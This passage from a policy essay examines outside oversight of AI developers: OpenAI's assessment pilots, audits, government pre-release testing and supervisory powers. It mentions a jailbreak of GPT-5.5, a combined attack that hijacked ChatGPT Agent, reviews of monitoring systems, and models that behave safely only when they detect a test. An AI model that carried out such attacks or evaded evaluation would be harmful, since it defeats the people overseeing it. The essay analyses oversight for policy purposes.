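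There is a good argument for requiring confirmation, because employees can misremember or know only part of a story, and a public accusation based on one conversation could be unfair. Financial auditors also ask a company's management to confirm important statements in writing. But if management refuses to give the basic confirmations that auditing standards require, the auditor declines to give an opinion on the accounts. Apollo could similarly decline to endorse any claim for which OpenAI refused to give an important confirmation.

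The rule on unapproved contacts is harder to defend because it discourages the people an assessor most needs to hear from, such as an engineer whose manager has dismissed a warning.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims, and will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions weaken its conclusions.

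### METR's single training run and Goodfire's debugging

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. This is a sensible place to start because OpenAI was late to notice the serious incidents in a run behind the Hugging Face prototype.

METR had wanted to do much more. In October it proposed a broad survey of misalignment and wrote that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, because they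 have not settled its scope.

In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examine OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises.

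OpenAI received a 61-page report on that pilot, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The new agreements with Apollo and Transluce improve on this. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards.

More access also gives assessors more material to analyze. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. OpenAI's largest training run will presumably produce far more material than anyone can read, so METR's conclusions will depend on how it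 chooses samples and how well it checks its own tools.

Goodfire has a different role from the other three. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

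Such help could make models safer, perhaps more quickly than a critical report would. But a specialist who helps repair a training run is badly placed to judge whether the repair was good enough, so OpenAI should not count Goodfire's approval of such a run as an independent challenge.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Much of the criticism is that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

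Access to Slack could help an assessor establish what happened to the warning that one OpenAI team noticed in May, before the Hugging Face attack. Internal messages could show who knew about it and whom they told. An assessor with access only to models and test results would learn little about this.

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. Balesni and two other dismissed researchers, all closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information with outsiders who were working with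 the company on safety. They may resent OpenAI, but they saw the negotiations at first hand.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Nathan Calvin finds METR's task extremely narrow, but considers the four projects reasonable if broader ones follow. thezvi also welcomes them, but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

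OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. This is a serious concern because the same few organisations assess several companies, and it justifies screening staff, issuing special devices and removing trade secrets from reports. But it doesn't explain why an assessor who has accepted all these precautions must notify OpenAI before listening to a worried engineer.

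The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it does not mean that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. The four organisations will have access that outsiders have rarely had, but less than an employee has, and OpenAI has not committed to a date for giving them employee-level access.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has kept its own pledge. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern in the field about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. It is evidence that Anthropic still submits to uncomfortable outside scrutiny, as it did when METR reviewed its risk reports, but it does not establish that evaluators there have the continuing access that an employee has.

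### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for another commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed with President Trump on 29 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as writing that under the accord "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

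The accord's three main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, the Associated Press reported in September. In other industries, internal controls are procedures that make sure a company follows its own rules, such as requiring a second signature before staff restart a suspended test. An auditor checks whether the procedures work, and the committee hears the result from someone other than the managers responsible for them.

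The structure is sound, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might still face legal action under ordinary consumer law. California is taking roughly that approach against OpenAI over its earlier assurances about testing. A company that openly left the accord would mainly risk bad publicity and the White House's displeasure.

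How much the accord requires also depends on what counts as an audit. In the pilots, Transluce will examine one family of tests and METR will examine one training run, so neither will audit OpenAI's safety controls as a whole. But thezvi considers it plausible that the pilots satisfy the accord. If so, the accord requires much less than Altman had promised 17 days before he signed it.

### Internal audit

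Companies in many industries also have an internal audit department. Its members are employees, but they report to the board or its audit committee rather than to the managers whose work they check. While a model tester might check whether a model can break into a network, an internal auditor checks whether the testers ran every required test, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results, and whether the person who approved the release had read the warnings.

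In June 2026, an internal auditor at OpenAI could have asked which hacking tests ran without reasoning monitors and who had the authority to stop them. To get answers, the auditor would have needed access to logs and messages, and enough standing that a busy research team could not ignore the request, but no expertise in attacking software.

An internal auditor can have this access permanently, which avoids most of the disputes over approved contacts and confidential documents. But internal auditors depend on the company, and if the chief executive can cut the audit department's budget or dismiss its head, they will learn which questions to avoid. The board committee therefore needs to control both decisions.

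Internal auditors can also fall into the habit Haddon-Cave criticised, by confirming that a Safeguards Report is complete without noticing that its central argument is weak. A developer needs technical assessors to look for flaws in the argument, and internal auditors to check whether the company acts on what they find.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require the kind of outside audit that California dropped from SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as part of SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

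A developer cannot cancel a compulsory audit after an unpleasant finding, as it could a pilot, but the auditor may be no more independent than a pilot's assessor. The developer commissions the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, who will hope to be hired again the following year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and lawmakers have had to limit it with rules on independence and outside inspection of the auditors.

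A compliance audit also compares a company's conduct with its obligations. An auditor who examined GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to interpret the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework. If the auditor accepted OpenAI's reading, they would find no breach. If not, OpenAI would face a formal adverse finding, and one from someone who had seen the internal documents would be much harder to dismiss than a watchdog group's complaint. The auditor's interpretation could matter more than the rest of the audit, so a summary that omitted it would be of little use.

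The duty to commission an audit does not itself give anyone the power to halt a launch. An auditor who reports some months after a release can influence the next release decision and perhaps give an enforcement agency evidence.

Audits will also need a technical solution to mutual distrust. Developers don't want to hand over their models, and evaluators don't want to reveal their questions, because a developer who knew them could train its model to pass. William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind write of a recent pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this guarantee to matter most for hacking tests and tests by governments.

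MINT Research connects the pilot with AVERI, which promotes AI auditing and endorsed the Illinois bill. AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Its founding paper, with 47 co-authors, defined four levels of assurance and argued that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Such levels could stop a developer from using the same word for a two-day document review and a four-month investigation.

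### What government testers see before a release

Unlike private assessors, government testers do not need the developer's business, and they may know about secret threats. But in the United States and Britain they depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary.

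According to the same announcement, the American centre received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and continued to attack it after the release. Its experts found two new security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

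The experts needed time to see that their first conclusion was wrong. If their work had ended with a short test before launch, they might have reported that the two flaws were harmless. They also made the discovery after the product's release, so it improved the safeguards but did not affect the original approval.

Testing before release is also difficult because developers often change safeguards until the last moment. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the final version blocked every verified severe jailbreak for hacking. The institute could not properly test that version.

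OpenAI's outside testers supported its claim that the model was safe to release, so Transformer slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for this. But OpenAI organised the testers' work, and those with the best claim to independence had examined safeguards that were no longer in use. A developer could ensure that the institute tests the final safeguards by freezing them a week before the launch and giving it that week to attack them. If the institute found a serious fault, the developer would have to repair it and start the week again.

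The American process remains hard to judge from outside. Google took part with Gemini 4 Argon, but the public cannot tell from this alone how long the testers had, which version they tested or whether Google changed anything in response. A developer could truthfully announce that government experts received a model before launch even if they had it for two days, found a serious flaw and never saw the fix.

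The centre could publish most of this without helping an attacker, including the dates of its access, whether it finished its tests, and whether any serious finding remained open on the day of release. A few lines for every model, including those with no problems, would keep readers from taking silence about one model as a sign of trouble. A developer that disliked the result could still refuse access next time, which may make officials cautious about what they publish.

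### The power to order a change

Bank supervision could be a model for stronger outside oversight of AI developers. A bank's outside auditor examines its accounts and gives an opinion on them. A bank supervisor can also examine the bank and, unlike an auditor, order it to make changes. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff were found to have opened accounts without customers' permission, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its governance and risk controls. The restriction lasted until 2025.

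A supervisor with such powers may still fail to use them in time. Supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. An AI supervisor would also face disagreement among experts about how to measure a model's danger. It could block a harmless model because of a badly designed test, or approve a dangerous one that behaved safely because it detected the test.

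Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases. His support carries some weight because he runs a company that such a power would restrict. The European Commission already has some powers of this kind over AI developers.

He also runs a company that could afford it. Anthropic can employ people to prepare evidence for a regulator and earn money from its existing products while it waits for a decision. A new competitor with one model and a few months of funding might not survive the delay. A licensing system could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, even if its supporters sincerely want it for safety.

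A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would spare small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that had built a very dangerous model and not yet sold anything. A threshold based on a model's abilities would match the danger more closely, but someone would first have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied. A government could reduce the burden on small developers by paying for that test. It could also set a deadline for its decision, after which the developer could proceed unless the government gave written reasons for refusing.
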